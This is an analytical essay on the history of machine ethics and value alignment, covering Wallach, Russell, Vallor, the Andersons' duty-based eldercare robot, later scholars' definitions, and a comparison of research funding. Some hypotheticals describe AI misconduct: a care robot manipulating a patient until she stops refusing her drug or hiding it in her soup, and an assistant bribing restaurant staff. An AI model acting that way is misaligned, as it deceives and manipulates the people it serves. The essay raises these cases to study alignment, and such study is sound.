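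Wallach and Allen returned to the complaint in about 2022, in a Carnegie Council podcast about a system called Delphi. Users typed in a situation and Delphi returned a moral verdict, such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay". Its developers, at the Allen Institute for AI (no connection with Colin Allen), had trained it on human judgements. It did badly on some easy cases. It classified mashing potatoes "violently" to feed one's children as wrong, but committing genocide to save a certain number of people as acceptable. Allen also entered a description of the Delphi project and got it to classify such a project as unacceptable.

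When Delphi appeared, Wallach asked some of the better-known machine ethicists whether its developers had consulted them. The developers had approached none of them. Allen said that the developers had considered programming moral principles from the top down, rejected this because philosophers had made no progress with it over the centuries, and concluded that only learning from the bottom up could work. They had not considered a hybrid, which Allen had been recommending since 2000.

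Allen partly blamed philosophers. He thought they qualified everything they said and liked to argue over unusual cases that separate one theory from another. Because they could not agree on which theory was correct, they couldn't tell an engineer which one to implement. He also blamed the confidence of computer scientists, who had changed the world in other ways and saw no reason to defer to people who had been stuck on the same questions for so long.

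Delphi is good evidence that some AI researchers still ignored machine ethicists in the 2020s. It is little evidence about Russell or the Future of Life Institute, who had nothing to do with it and had responded to Wallach quite quickly. The Institute awarded Wallach's grant within six months of the Puerto Rico conference, and Russell agreed to be a co-chair even though Wallach had, in effect, just told him that his idea was not new.

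The Institute's later meetings also included machine ethicists. Wallach spoke at Asilomar in January 2017, and his slides listed more than a dozen fields that he thought the AI researchers should know about, with machine ethics near the top. He and both Andersons took part in the Long Beach workshop that December. In the final report, Russell called the Hastings workshops "very helpful" for refining his ideas and relating them to older work on human welfare. By 2018, Russell, Rossi and Marchant were on the advisory board of a project Wallach had co-founded on the international governance of AI.

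Rossi proposed and helped to organise an academic conference on AI, ethics and society, which first met in New Orleans in 2018. That year Wallach said, with some satisfaction, that his own workshops were "no longer groundbreaking", because so many AI conferences now mixed the disciplines.

### An approach that was too simple

According to the workshop report, participants with a background in ethics felt that value alignment, as its proponents first described it, "lacked rigor and was unlikely to be successful". Vallor's chapter gives the fullest argument for this, roughly that what people do and prefer is an unreliable guide to what they ought to do. She and Wallach went further in *Moral machines: From value alignment to embodied virtue* (2020), arguing that very advanced AI would be safe only if it had something like a moral character, and that giving it one was a better long-term goal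 than value alignment.

In *An ethos for the future with Wendell Wallach*, an episode of the Machine Ethics Podcast, one of the speakers puts the objection more rudely, calling value alignment "what the computer scientists like to think machine ethics is".

The political theorist Heather Roff objected to the word "values". She worked on autonomous weapons, not machine ethics, and had won one of the Institute's 2015 grants. In January 2017 she attended a meeting on beneficial AI, probably the one at Asilomar, and then complained in a post on the blog Duck of Minerva that AI researchers said "values" when they meant the user's preferences. More broadly, she charged that "no one appears to have the terms clear", and that nobody could design a beneficial system without clarifying them.

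Roff distinguished subjective values, which matter from one person's point of view, from objective values, such as rights and duties, which, if any exist, hold whatever anyone prefers. She imagined a user sending an AI assistant to the pharmacy for medicine. The user wants it quickly, but the assistant should still obey the traffic laws, wait in line and pay. If it has learned nothing but its user's preferences, it will do these things only if the user cares about them. To behave well for every user, it would have to understand other people's rights and know when to refuse a request. Its designers would then have to decide what is good for people in general, which is a much larger problem than giving a user what he wants.

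She also thought that deciding whose preferences count was a political choice that designers were already making. Her examples were programs used in criminal sentencing, housing applications and job interviews. Political scientists, economists and philosophers had long studied such questions, so the AI community "may in fact need us".

An unsigned reply beneath the post suggested instead that the machine keep a large store of past cases, each with a judgement on whether the action had been acceptable, and search for the closest match to a proposed action. The writer thought this might capture context better than maximising a score. The proposal resembles the case-based moral reasoning that Bruce McLaren had worked on in machine ethics.

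The writer Adam Elkus criticised Russell on similar grounds. He argued that few human values are universal, so anyone who builds values into a machine must first decide whose values to use. He accused Russell of thinking that programmers could "sidestep these social questions". The Future of Life Institute's *Too smart for our own good?* replies that Elkus built straw men from out-of-context pieces of an old interview with Russell, but concedes that Elkus made "some good points" about the difficulty of programming ethics into AI.

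Roff and Elkus were right that early descriptions of value alignment were vague about whose values a machine should learn. By 2018 Russell accepted that his model of one person and one machine needed to be extended to many people with conflicting preferences, some of them malicious. He wrote that the Hastings workshops had been "extremely useful" in showing why this part of the problem also belonged to the social sciences.

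Wallach did not claim that machine ethics had done much better in practice. When the Future of Life Institute's interviewer asked him in 2019 for examples of working systems, he answered, "There really isn't much." He thought both fields had done things in the wrong order, and he was still waiting for either to produce a breakthrough that worked in a real machine. In 2025, Vishwanath and Slavkovik judged that neither field was closer than the other to securing ethical behaviour from AI.

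### Money and attention

No machine ethicist seems to have said outright that the name "value alignment" took money from the field. A few came close.

Vallor wrote in the Hastings report that many machine ethicists feared that hype about AGI would distract policymakers and researchers and "divert limited funding" from more pressing risks to speculative work on containing superintelligence. She didn't name these ethicists. Their worry was about funding priorities, and would have applied whatever the research was called. Vallor thought that value alignment and machine ethics need not compete if there was enough money and talent for both, though she admitted that this was hard to achieve in practice.

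Wallach made a sharper complaint in 2022 with Anja Kaspersen, a diplomat who had attended all three of his workshops. In the Carnegie Council's *Long-termism*, an essay against giving priority to the distant future, they wrote that institutes studying the existential risks of AGI get much of their funding from "the very same billionaires" who are enthusiastically developing AI. They added that research on the harm AI applications were already doing was "much harder—if not impossible" to fund. This complaint, too, was about who pays for work on existential risk, and the neglected research they had in mind was on the social harms of commercial AI, a much wider subject than building moral machines.

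In his 2018 lecture, Wallach said that a few computer scientists had thought through initial projects in machine ethics, "only a few of which have received substantial investment to date". He suggested that his and Allen's book had been far ahead of its time, and did not blame Russell or anyone else. At a press briefing in Washington in February 2016, he had recommended that 10% of research funding for AI and robotics go to studying and adapting to the effects of intelligent machines on society.

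The stronger claim, that a new name drew the money, therefore looks like a later summary. It combines these remarks about funding with Wallach's separate remark that value alignment was another form of machine ethics. Wallach would have been in an awkward position to make that claim, since he had paid for his workshops with what he called "some of Elon Musk's money". The workshop report called for foundations and governments to fund as many approaches as possible, whether they were called value alignment or machine ethics.

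He said in the lecture that "value alignment" was still "the predominant language within the AI community", although philosophers and computer scientists had been working on the problem for ten years before Russell used the phrase. He had a similar complaint about the name of Moral Machine, a website on which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked the public what self-driving cars should do in fatal dilemmas. "They knew where they had gotten the term from," he said. But in 2019 he reported that citations of his and Allen's book, *Moral Machines*, were still increasing and that Oxford University Press had asked for an update.

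## Whether value alignment was the same problem as machine ethics

According to the rebranding claim, value alignment is the older problem of machine ethics under a new name. Wallach came close to saying this, but neither he nor anyone else seems to have set the argument out in full. It needs three premises:

1. Both fields ask how a machine's choices can respect human values.
2. Machine ethics already had methods for making a machine's choices do so.
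3. Value alignment added no new question.

Value alignment was the same problem as machine ethics only if the two fields had the same goal, methods and questions. A new field can share an older one's goal and even its methods, yet include questions that the older one did not.

### Two meanings of "value"

The easiest premise to support is that value alignment and machine ethics share a goal. Wallach's workshop report discusses whether anyone can design systems that "honor human values in their choices and actions", and it presents the two as approaches to that task. In her chapter of the report, Shannon Vallor agrees that both groups want AI that is safe and benefits people.

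But the two groups often meant different things by "values". In a passage from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, reprinted in Noema, Russell blames much of the confusion on this word. In ordinary speech, values are what people draw on to resolve moral dilemmas, while in economics and AI, value is roughly the same as utility, a measure of how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". Russell wanted the technical meaning and recommended speaking of preferences instead.

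He also denied that the goal was to give machines ethics so that they could resolve moral dilemmas. He pointed out that a dilemma has good arguments on both sides, so a machine could resolve most dilemmas the wrong way without causing a catastrophe. Machine ethicists, by contrast, wanted machines that could handle such dilemmas.

If Russell had called his problem "preference alignment", fewer people would have taken it for machine ethics. But he published this clarification four years after Puerto Rico. In 2015 he wrote that domestic robots would need to share much of the human value system, and an ethicist could reasonably have read "value" in its ordinary sense. The first premise is therefore true if "human values" covers both moral principles and personal preferences, but that describes the problem very broadly.

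### What machine ethics already had

Wallach's strongest evidence is that he and Allen had described machines that learn values. The workshop report calls value alignment "a bottom-up approach to the development of moral machines". In *Moral Machines*, he and Allen had suggested that a learning system might acquire virtues, much as Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 that a machine might become intelligent if it were educated like a child.

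The report also concedes that the learning algorithms of 2008 were not good enough for this. Researchers in machine ethics had named this type of design and described its weaknesses, but they had very few working examples. Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning, a method from his own machine learning research. The Andersons had a working program, but it learned from ethicists' judgements about the right answer, not from observing what people do.

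In 2019 Wallach also told the Future of Life Institute that the first experiments in value alignment were "in effect" machine ethics experiments, because the machines available could do only fairly simple things. This is a fair description of the experiments, but it doesn't settle their purpose. Two researchers could build the same household robot, one to see whether it can behave decently in a house and the other to test a method that would have to keep working in a machine much cleverer than its designers. They could run identical trials and disagree about whether the results were any good.

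### A patient refuses her medication

The workshop report's example of the modest problems that machine ethicists worked on is a housebound patient refusing the drugs a robot brings. This scenario has become less futuristic. Berlinger (2026) describes ElliQ, a companion robot that tracks its user's medications and can notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell.

Michael and Susan Anderson worked on this sort of case for years. In *Scientific American* they reported that they had given a robot an ethical principle for deciding how often to remind a patient to take a medication. They followed the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties and that a stronger duty can override a weaker one. Ross offered no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case, so the Andersons had a program learn one. *MedEthEx*, by Anderson and colleagues, describes an early version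 that learned from cases of one type of medical dilemma and then advised health care workers on new ones.

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, score six possible actions for an eldercare robot. A positive score means the action satisfies a duty, and a negative score means it violates one. The table leaves out three duties, including preventing harm, on which every action scored zero in this situation. The totals are plain addition and are not part of the Andersons' method.

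| Action | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Do good to patient | Respect autonomy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge battery | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Remind patient | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Engage patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Warn patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Notify someone | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The robot's principle selects the reminder. Adding up the scores could not have settled the choice, because reminding, charging and seeking a task all total −1. Reminding scores two points higher on commitments than either alternative, but two points lower than charging on readiness and two points lower than seeking a task on the patient's good. In this situation, the principle therefore ranks commitments above both readiness and the patient's good.

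Suppose the patient refuses the pill, and the robot can either accept her refusal or notify a nurse. Notifying still scores −2 on autonomy, and accepting scores 0. The remaining figures are invented, and the learning is much simpler than the Andersons'. If the pill is a vitamin, neither action affects harm, and the ethicists who train the robot say it should accept. If the pill is a heart drug, accepting scores −2 on preventing harm and notifying scores 0, and the ethicists say it should notify.

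Both judgements fit the principle "notify if this improves the harm score by enough", where enough could mean one point or two. The ethicists therefore also have to judge the case of a blood-pressure pill, where notifying improves the score by one point, from −1 for accepting to 0 for notifying. If they say that the robot should accept, it has learned to notify only for an improvement of two points, and it can give that principle as its reason.

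A robot that learns preferences would ask what this patient wants. From her past behaviour and that of similar patients, it estimates a 70% chance that she has thought about the heart drug and doesn't want it, and a 30% chance that she is confused about what it is for. Accepting her refusal counts as 0. Notifying the nurse is worth −10 to her if she has made up her mind, because it is an intrusion, and +40 if she is confused (all invented numbers). The robot can also ask her first, which costs 1 for the bother, and then notify only if she turns out to be confused:

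accepting = 0

notifying at once = 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 40 = 5

asking first = 0.3 × 40 − 1 = 11

The robot asks, assuming it can rely on her answer. For a vitamin, if notifying is worth only +2 when she is confused, asking has an expected value of 0.3 × 2 − 1 = −0.4 and notifying at once has one of −6.4, so the robot leaves her alone.

The two robots act the same way in the vitamin case, and in the heart drug case if the patient is confused. If she understands the risk and still refuses, the preference learner accepts her decision, but the duty-based robot notifies the nurse because its harm scores don't depend on her reasons. An ethicist who thinks competent patients have a right to refuse would object to notifying the nurse. The Andersons could respond by scoring notification as a smaller violation of autonomy when the patient is confused, and by adding judged cases of both confused patients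 and patients who understand the risk.

The preference learner also has a problem when other people's wishes count. Suppose the patient's daughter wants to know about missed doses, and notification is worth +15 to her. Notifying then scores −10 + 15 = 5 even when the patient has made up her mind, so the robot overrides a competent adult because her daughter's preference is strong enough. The Andersons knew this problem from utilitarianism. They had described a very similar algorithm, which multiplied the intensity, duration and probability of each person's pleasure and added up the results. They preferred Ross's duties partly because such a sum can sacrifice one person's rights for other people's benefit.

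Both methods are incomplete. The Andersons treated gathering information as a separate challenge, so their method does not determine whether the patient is confused. People must also choose the duties and assign the scores. A preference learner needs no list of duties, but its designers must decide which of the patient's preferences count. In his essay for Wallach's report, Russell mentions Daniel Kahneman's argument that a person's experiencing self and remembering self disagree about how desirable an experience is, and asks which of them a machine should serve. He also warns that machines can change what people want. For a robot that scores well when its patient is content, the easiest strategy might be to wear her down until she stops refusing.

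### Whether utilities have any moral content

In her main argument in Wallach's report, Vallor writes that the utility functions, rewards and preferences used in value alignment "carry no intrinsic ethical significance" because, unlike justice, duty and virtue, they describe an immoral agent just as well as a moral one. A value-aligned machine could therefore remain entirely amoral in its own reasoning as long as its goals matched people's, whereas machine ethicists wanted a machine with some ethical intelligence of its own.

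Vallor illustrates the difficulty with the trade-off between autonomy and safety. People think it wrong to lock an adult in a padded room to keep him safe, but many accept seat belt laws and mandatory vaccination. There is no fixed rule for making these trade-offs, yet people make them and can defend them with reasons. She doubts that a machine could infer those reasons from preferences, since neither what people say they want now nor what they did in the past reliably shows what they ought to do.

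Her second argument is about learning from behaviour. An ethical person does things because they are right, rather than making them right by doing them. A machine that learned only the pattern of the person's actions would miss this. It could not explain its intentions, negotiate when values conflict, or learn properly from a moral mistake.

Russell's essay in the same report gives nearly the opposite view. He imagines Alice and Bob, who each give a dollar to Connie, a homeless woman with two children. Alice gives by reflex. Bob is moved by Connie's situation and considers giving the money to a shelter instead before he decides. Russell accepts that Bob's response may have a value that Alice's lacks, but he thinks this is much harder to say if Alice and Bob are machines without any experience. He argues that people build machines to bring about consequences, and that if the consequences are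 identical, the computations that led to them don't matter morally.

The example works only because Russell stipulates that Alice and Bob act identically. Vallor worries that they would not do so for long. If Connie's children needed a doctor more than a dollar, Bob might notice, but Alice would not. Russell could agree that Bob is then the better machine because he produces better consequences. Much of their disagreement is therefore about the engineering question of whether a machine without moral concepts can keep behaving well in situations unlike the ones it learned from. No experiment had settled this when they wrote.

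Wallach and Vallor's 2020 argument that very advanced AI needs a moral character is difficult to support. Vallor had earlier described machines with practical wisdom as purely hypothetical. She had also warned that building them might require artificial emotions, and might be wrong if it meant creating beings that could suffer. She acknowledged that a defender of value alignment could also call the project dangerous, because a machine with its own moral judgement might revise its ethics in ways people would regret.

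Machine ethicists did not all share the aim. The Andersons thought virtue theory was irrelevant to machines because only a machine's actions mattered, but they insisted that a machine be able to justify its actions by a principle. They were therefore closer to Russell than to Wallach and Vallor on whether machines need good character, but closer to Vallor on whether machines need reasons for what they do.

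Russell insists that he does not propose to install values. This holds fairly well for one person and one machine, but with many people, somebody has to decide how to combine their preferences. Russell told Noema that a simple utilitarian AI would add up everyone's utilities, and that this would respect cultural differences, since an action affecting only one group would reflect only that group's preferences. But adding utilities equally is a contested moral theory. When he discussed a religious belief that requires killing someone, he said that the victim's right to life takes priority every time, which treats the right as an absolute rule rather than a strong preference to be added to the others. In his essay he also asks whether machines should ignore preferences that come from sadism or envy, a question that observing behaviour cannot answer.

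### The questions that value alignment added

The third premise, that value alignment added no new question, is the weakest. Russell's essay for Wallach's report relies on his model of a person and a robot as partners in a game where the robot is unsure what the person wants. How a machine should act when it does not know its own objective is a different question from which moral principle it should follow.

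A machine meant to satisfy people's preferences has to allow for their mistakes when it interprets what they do. It may also change those preferences, as Russell thought social media algorithms had already done by pushing users toward more extreme and therefore more predictable views.

Another question is how a machine should serve people who disagree about facts. Russell and two colleagues showed that it should change how much weight it gives each person depending on whose predictions come true. Suppose two people share a farming robot, and one expects a wet summer while the other expects a dry one. Each would happily accept less influence if her forecast fails in return for more if it succeeds, because each expects to be right. But after a dry summer, the robot gives less weight to the person who expected a wet one, merely because she misjudged the weather. Russell called this a new puzzle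 and thought its consequences for moral philosophy "unsettling".

Machine ethicists typically worried that a robot would lack the sensitivity its job required, while Russell worried that a capable machine would pursue a wrongly stated objective too well. Designers can reset a weak machine whose effects are local and try again, but they may not be able to do this with a machine more capable than they are.

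Some alignment researchers concluded that work on ethically sensitive robots was not central to controlling superintelligence. The workshop report sensibly replies that nobody can foresee what such systems will be made of, and that the technology may well develop from solutions to nearer-term problems. This is a reason for the two groups to work together, but it does not make their questions the same.

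Machine ethicists had given some thought to very capable machines. The Future of Life Institute's interviewer describes *Moral Machines* as a map of several fields, including Friendly AI. But according to the workshop report, scaling up to human-level moral agents was "secondary" to taking first steps with simple systems. Value alignment, in turn, left out questions central to machine ethics, such as whether a machine can be a moral agent and whether it must be able to justify what it does.

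Wallach's phrase "very different projects" therefore fits the evidence better than the claim that value alignment was just machine ethics renamed. The evidence does support a weaker version of the claim. Russell proposed that machines learn values by watching people, and many of his colleagues did not know that machine ethicists had already identified and criticised this kind of design.

### Where later scholars put the boundary

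Ten years after the Puerto Rico conference, the boundary between the two fields was unclear enough that several scholars wrote papers about it. Vishwanath and Slavkovik observed in 2025 that people often used the two names interchangeably. They consider the fields "disparate" but overlapping in places. In their view, machine ethicists try to build ethical theories into AI, while alignment researchers try to make AI behave as people intend, and alignment research has a "rather weak" connection to ethics.

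One of their sources lists four objectives for alignment: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. They place the overlap with machine ethics in ethicality. Machine ethicists mostly use moral theories, such as those of Kant and Aristotle, while alignment researchers who write about values tend to borrow from political philosophy, where the problem is to find fair terms for people who will go on disagreeing.

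Machine ethics and value alignment no longer differ in their methods as they did in 2015. Vishwanath and Slavkovik cite machine ethicists who use reinforcement learning and large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. They also mention projects presented as belonging to both fields, including Delphi, a program that made moral judgments about what its users typed in.

Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, instead classifies alignment by the aim, scope and constituency of the standard chosen for a system. The aim may be safety, morality, legality or the user's intent. The scope may be the outcome or the way the system achieves it. The constituency is whoever judges the result, either an individual or a larger group. Baum treats alignment as a matter of degree, so a system is more aligned when more of its behaviour meets the chosen standard.

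In Baum's example, an AI assistant books the table its user wanted for a wedding anniversary, but may have bribed the staff to get it. Likewise, a care robot that hid the heart drug in its patient's soup would achieve the medical outcome in a way most people would condemn.

Baum also imagines that philosophers discover the true moral theory and engineers program it into every machine. A family sends its robot to do the weekly shopping, and the robot never comes back, because the theory requires it to help the world's poorest people instead. A perfectly moral machine could therefore fail to do what its owner reasonably asked. If he is right, even complete success in machine ethics would leave part of alignment unsolved.

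Baum treats machine ethics as the part of alignment concerned with getting machines to act for the right moral reasons, whereas Wallach had treated value alignment as one form of machine ethics. Both classifications make sense because the two men define the terms differently. Wallach used "machine ethics" for any way of making machines sensitive to values, and "value alignment" for the learning of values from behaviour. Baum uses "alignment" for every standard a machine might meet and reserves "machine ethics" for explicit moral reasoning. The rebranding claim requires the two terms to mean the same thing, which they do not under either set of definitions.

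Baum, who belongs to a machine ethics research group, argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning need explicit moral reasoning to behave ethically in unfamiliar situations. He supports this with arguments about the limits of testing, not by comparing working systems.

Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025), in *Desired behaviors*, ask where the ethical demand for alignment came from. They distinguish four senses of "alignment" in work on LLMs. The first is a technical sense from sequence modelling. The second refers to the ethical evaluation of a trained model's outputs, and the third to further training that steers the model away from undesired behaviour. The fourth is used in philosophical discussions of existential risk.

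Schwerzmann and Campolo conclude that the ethics of alignment is fundamentally about control. Developers train a model to reproduce statistical patterns, the model doesn't behave as people expect, and alignment is supposed to close the gap. This counts against the rebranding claim because it traces the moral language of alignment to an engineering problem rather than to the project of building moral machines. But they are writing about the LLMs of the 2020s, so their account is weaker evidence of what Russell and his colleagues had in mind in 2015. Schwerzmann and Campolo regard the focus on control as a loss because they think it makes people less able to form substantive ethical judgements and to decide politically how to live with AI.

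Some alignment researchers have meanwhile moved closer to Vallor. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues challenge an assumption they consider part of the field's dominant practice, that preferences adequately represent human values. They recommend aligning a system with standards suited to its social role and having everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. For a care robot, such standards might look much like a nurse's professional duties. The Andersons had started from the principles of biomedical ethics almost twenty years earlier.

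### Friendly AI under a new name

The claim that "value alignment" was a new name for an old problem is more convincing if the old name is Friendly AI. Wallach himself referred to "friendly AI and what became value alignment" when he spoke to the Future of Life Institute, and he contrasted both with machine ethics because both began by assuming very intelligent machines. Yudkowsky's story of an AI that destroys humanity while solving a mathematical problem describes the same danger as Russell's optimiser whose objective leaves out some variables. Both men also thought that no list of prohibitions could be complete, and that the machine would have to find out what people really want in some other way.

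The change of name happened largely within Yudkowsky's own circle, since he and his institute adopted the word "alignment". People who had always used "machine ethics" kept using it, including the Andersons in 2017 and Baum's research group in 2025. Wallach nevertheless seems to have felt that the new phrase was displacing it.

Even so, Russell changed more than the name. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal relied on idealised preferences that he offered no way to compute. Russell started with the preferences people already have, gave a mathematical model of how a machine could learn them, and applied the phrase to household robots and self-driving cars as well as to superintelligence. Machine ethicists were already working in this area, so it is not surprising that they recognised the problem as theirs.

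## Whether the new name brought the money and attention

Value alignment could have drawn money away from machine ethics even if the two fields studied different questions. The complaint that it did so rests on three claims: machine ethics had little money, value alignment got a lot, and the wording caused the difference. Grant records can largely settle the first two. The third is much harder to settle because it depends on what donors would have done if Russell had called his problem something else.

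### The founders' grants

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for some of the earliest work in machine ethics. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen received $110,631 for 2005 and 2006, according to the NSF award record *Towards Machine Ethics*. They planned to build two prototype programs, one of which would learn how to weigh competing duties, and to organise a symposium in autumn 2005.

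A second grant, described in NSF's *A General Ethical Dilemma Analyzer*, gave Michael Anderson's university $76,243 to develop a general method for discovering ethical principles. It ran from September 2011 to May 2015 and averaged about $20,000 a year.

Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward ensuring ethical behavior from autonomous systems*, also acknowledge a third NSF grant. The NSF summary describes a plan to give an eldercare robot an ethical principle, test it in a simulated assisted-living home, and then repeat the work with a real robot in a laboratory. The copy of the record on the website Grantome omits the amount. The same NSF programme officer, Ephraim Glinert, handled all three grants, so the Andersons' federal support may have depended heavily on one official.

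The US Army gave Ronald Arkin $300,000 over three years for his work on armed robots. He spent the first year surveying soldiers, roboticists and policymakers, the second designing the system, and the third building and testing it. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that the project was "a hard sell". When he raised robot ethics at an Army strategy meeting, he was surprised that nobody laughed him out of the room. The grant was far smaller than any he had previously received from the Defense Department, and he suspected that this reflected the department's limited enthusiasm for the subject.

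These sums support the first part of the complaint for the years before 2014. The Andersons' two grants of known size total $186,874, only slightly more than the Future of Life Institute later gave Wallach for three workshops.

### Three larger projects in 2014

In May 2014, half a year before Russell's Edge comment, the US Office of Naval Research announced $7.5 million over five years for what was plainly machine ethics research at Tufts, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, Brown, Yale and Georgetown, as Tucker (2014) reported in *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals*. The researchers were to study how to give robots a sense of right and wrong. The project's page at Tufts describes three steps: find out what human moral competence consists of, model it in interactions between people and robots, and demonstrate robots that can reason and act ethically.

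Paul Bello, who ran the cognitive science programme at the Office of Naval Research, gave Tucker a practical reason for the award. Google's self-driving cars were already legal in several states, researchers were "playing catch-up" on the ethics, and the Navy did not want to be similarly unprepared where lives were at stake. Even an unarmed robot might have to decide whom to evacuate first in a disaster. The Navy had paid for related work before, including *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a report on the risks and ethics of military robots.

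Later that year, the University of Liverpool's *New research will help robots know their limits* (2014) announced a £1.4 million project with Sheffield and the University of the West of England (UWE Bristol), funded by Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). Liverpool's researchers specialised in formal verification, which means proving mathematically what decisions a system will make. According to UWE Bristol's *Verifiable Autonomy*, the Bristol team's job was to build robots that could behave ethically. One example was a self-driving car that must either hit a car cutting across its path or brake so hard that the car behind cannot stop.

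Even earlier, in January 2014, the French National Research Agency (ANR) began funding ETHICAA, a project on software agents that can manage ethical conflicts with no good solution. It provided €993,788 over 48 months. ANR's *ETHICs and Autonomous Agents* names two test cases, a drone that a person and a software agent operate together and a social network where agents manage their owners' privacy. The researchers wanted an agent to combine several ethical principles because philosophers had not shown any one of them to be best.

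### The comparison in dollars per year

The table divides each grant by its length in years to make grants of different lengths easier to compare. It converts pounds at $1.57 and euros at $1.36, roughly the exchange rates when the British and French projects began, and rounds the annual figures.

| Funding | Total | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, the Andersons and Armen | $110,631 | 2005–2006 | $55,000 |
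| US Army, Arkin | $300,000 | Three years, proposed in 2006 | $100,000 |
| NSF, dilemma analyser | $76,243 | September 2011–May 2015 | $20,000 |
| ANR, ETHICAA | €993,788 | Four years from January 2014 | $340,000 |
| Office of Naval Research | $7,500,000 | Five years from 2014 | $1,500,000 |
| EPSRC, Verifiable Autonomy | £1,400,000 | September 2014–March 2019 | $480,000 |
| 2015 grant programme, all 37 awards | $6,704,830 | Up to three years from September 2015 | $2,230,000 |
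| 2015 grant programme, learning human values | $639,939 | Up to three years from September 2015 | $210,000 |
| Open Philanthropy, Center for Human-Compatible AI | $5,555,550 | Five years from 2016 | $1,110,000 |
| Open Philanthropy, OpenAI | $30,000,000 | Three years from 2017 | $10,000,000 |

The three projects that began in 2014 received about $2.3 million a year between them, slightly more than all 37 awards in the 2015 programme. Only four of those awards concerned learning human values, and together they received about $210,000 a year, roughly a seventh of the Navy grant alone.

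This comparison is rough. The table doesn't include every grant in either field, and another large grant on either side would change the balance. Only part of the British project concerned ethics. If a third of its funding is counted, the total for the three projects falls to about $2 million a year. Some of the 2015 projects lasted only one or two years, so the programme spent more per year at the start than it did on average.

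The gap between the Navy grant and the value-learning awards is smaller after subtracting overheads, but still large. The Future of Life Institute let universities take at most 15% for overheads, while American universities commonly charge government agencies much more. If the universities in the Navy project added 50% to their direct costs, a hypothetical but realistic rate, $1.5 million a year would pay for $1 million of research.

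So machine ethics was not poor in 2015 compared with its new rival, but the Andersons could still reasonably feel short of money. The University of Hartford, where Michael Anderson worked, was not among the five universities in the Navy project, and most of the new money was for robotics work in large research groups.

Value alignment became better funded than machine ethics later than the complaint suggests. Even Russell's Berkeley centre started with less money per year than the Navy was spending on moral robots. The big change came in 2017, when OpenAI received a grant for what the funder, Open Philanthropy, called "alignment research", though OpenAI did much besides research on human values. By 2018, when Wallach contrasted the small investment in machine ethics with the popularity of Russell's phrase, value alignment did have more money, at least if "alignment" has its broader meaning.

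### When Musk made his pledge

If the term "value alignment" attracted Musk's money, it must have done so quickly, because his $10 million commitment became public on 15 January 2015, no more than two weeks after the Puerto Rico conference. According to Wallach's workshop report, Musk made the commitment during the meeting, while according to Open Philanthropy, he announced it afterwards. Both may be right, since he could have promised the money privately first. Wallach had worked on moral machines for more than a decade and first heard the term at that conference, so it cannot have been in wide use.

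Musk could have heard Russell's phrase there too, but he had other reasons to give. CSER, the Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival, already listed him as an adviser when it welcomed his gift, and it described the programme's aim as "safe and beneficial" AI. When Kumar announced the winners, he traced the gift to the open letter. Neither the letter nor the call for proposals that followed contains Russell's phrase.

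The Future of Life Institute also kept its earlier wording for grants after "value alignment" became popular. In December 2017 it was running a workshop on the ethics of value alignment, and one of its Asilomar principles already had that heading. Yet in its next call for proposals, the *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017), published that month, the Institute again asked how to make AI "robust and beneficial". This suggests that it did not think the term "value alignment" was what brought in donors or good applicants.

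### Explanations that do not depend on the name

Several other events in or shortly before 2015 could explain the money. A good explanation has to account for why these donors preferred this subject to machine ethics, but some of the usual explanations account only for why all kinds of AI research were getting more money.

Progress in deep learning is one of these. Selman told Wallach that after 20 or 30 years, researchers like him had begun to think computer vision and speech recognition were "essentially unsolved (and possibly unsolvable) problems". Deep learning removed that doubt, and AI safety began to look less like science fiction. But the same progress helped both fields, because better perception also made care robots and self-driving cars more plausible, and Bello gave self-driving cars as a reason for the Navy grant.

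Fear of catastrophe would have made funders more selective about which research to support. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and Kumar links the programme's launch to warnings from Bill Gates, Hawking and Musk himself that powerful AI might have "potentially disastrous" consequences. Research on when a robot should remind a patient to take her pills would do little to reassure someone with that fear. The largest of the 2015 awards also went to Bostrom's policy centre, which had neither "ethics" nor "alignment" as its main subject. It's hard to say how much the book itself mattered, since Bostrom had been making similar arguments for years and Musk publicly credited the AI researchers.

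The donors' own priorities best explain the difference. Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority within its programme on global catastrophic risks, and it defined the risks it cared about as deliberate misuse and "catastrophic accidents" as AI became more capable. It was already looking for research on those risks before the competition's winners were chosen. The Future of Life Institute similarly gave priority to work that would still matter if AI became far more capable than it was then.

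The Future of Life Institute also wanted to fund research that would otherwise go undone because it was too long-term, speculative or far from the mainstream for conventional funders. It told applicants that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally not be a good candidate for money from the NSF, companies or DARPA, the US military's research agency, and vice versa. By then, the NSF had supported the Andersons' research several times. Read literally, this rule counted against ordinary machine ethics because public agencies were already willing to pay for it.

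Russell's standing must have mattered too. Musk wanted to back a cause that leading AI researchers took seriously, and Russell's name came first on their letter. Open Philanthropy later cited his reputation as a reason for funding his centre. Machine ethics also had computer scientists, but nobody with a comparable position in mainstream AI had made it their main cause. It is difficult to separate the effect of Russell's reputation from the effect of the term "value alignment", because the term was his too.

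One way to separate them is to imagine changing only the titles. If Russell had called his 2015 proposal "Machine Ethics for Highly Capable Systems", he would very probably still have won, because the call listed machine ethics among its topics and the reviewers would have seen the same mathematics and publications. If the Andersons had called their eldercare robot a project in value alignment, reviewers would still have asked how it was relevant to much more capable machines and why the NSF could not pay for it.

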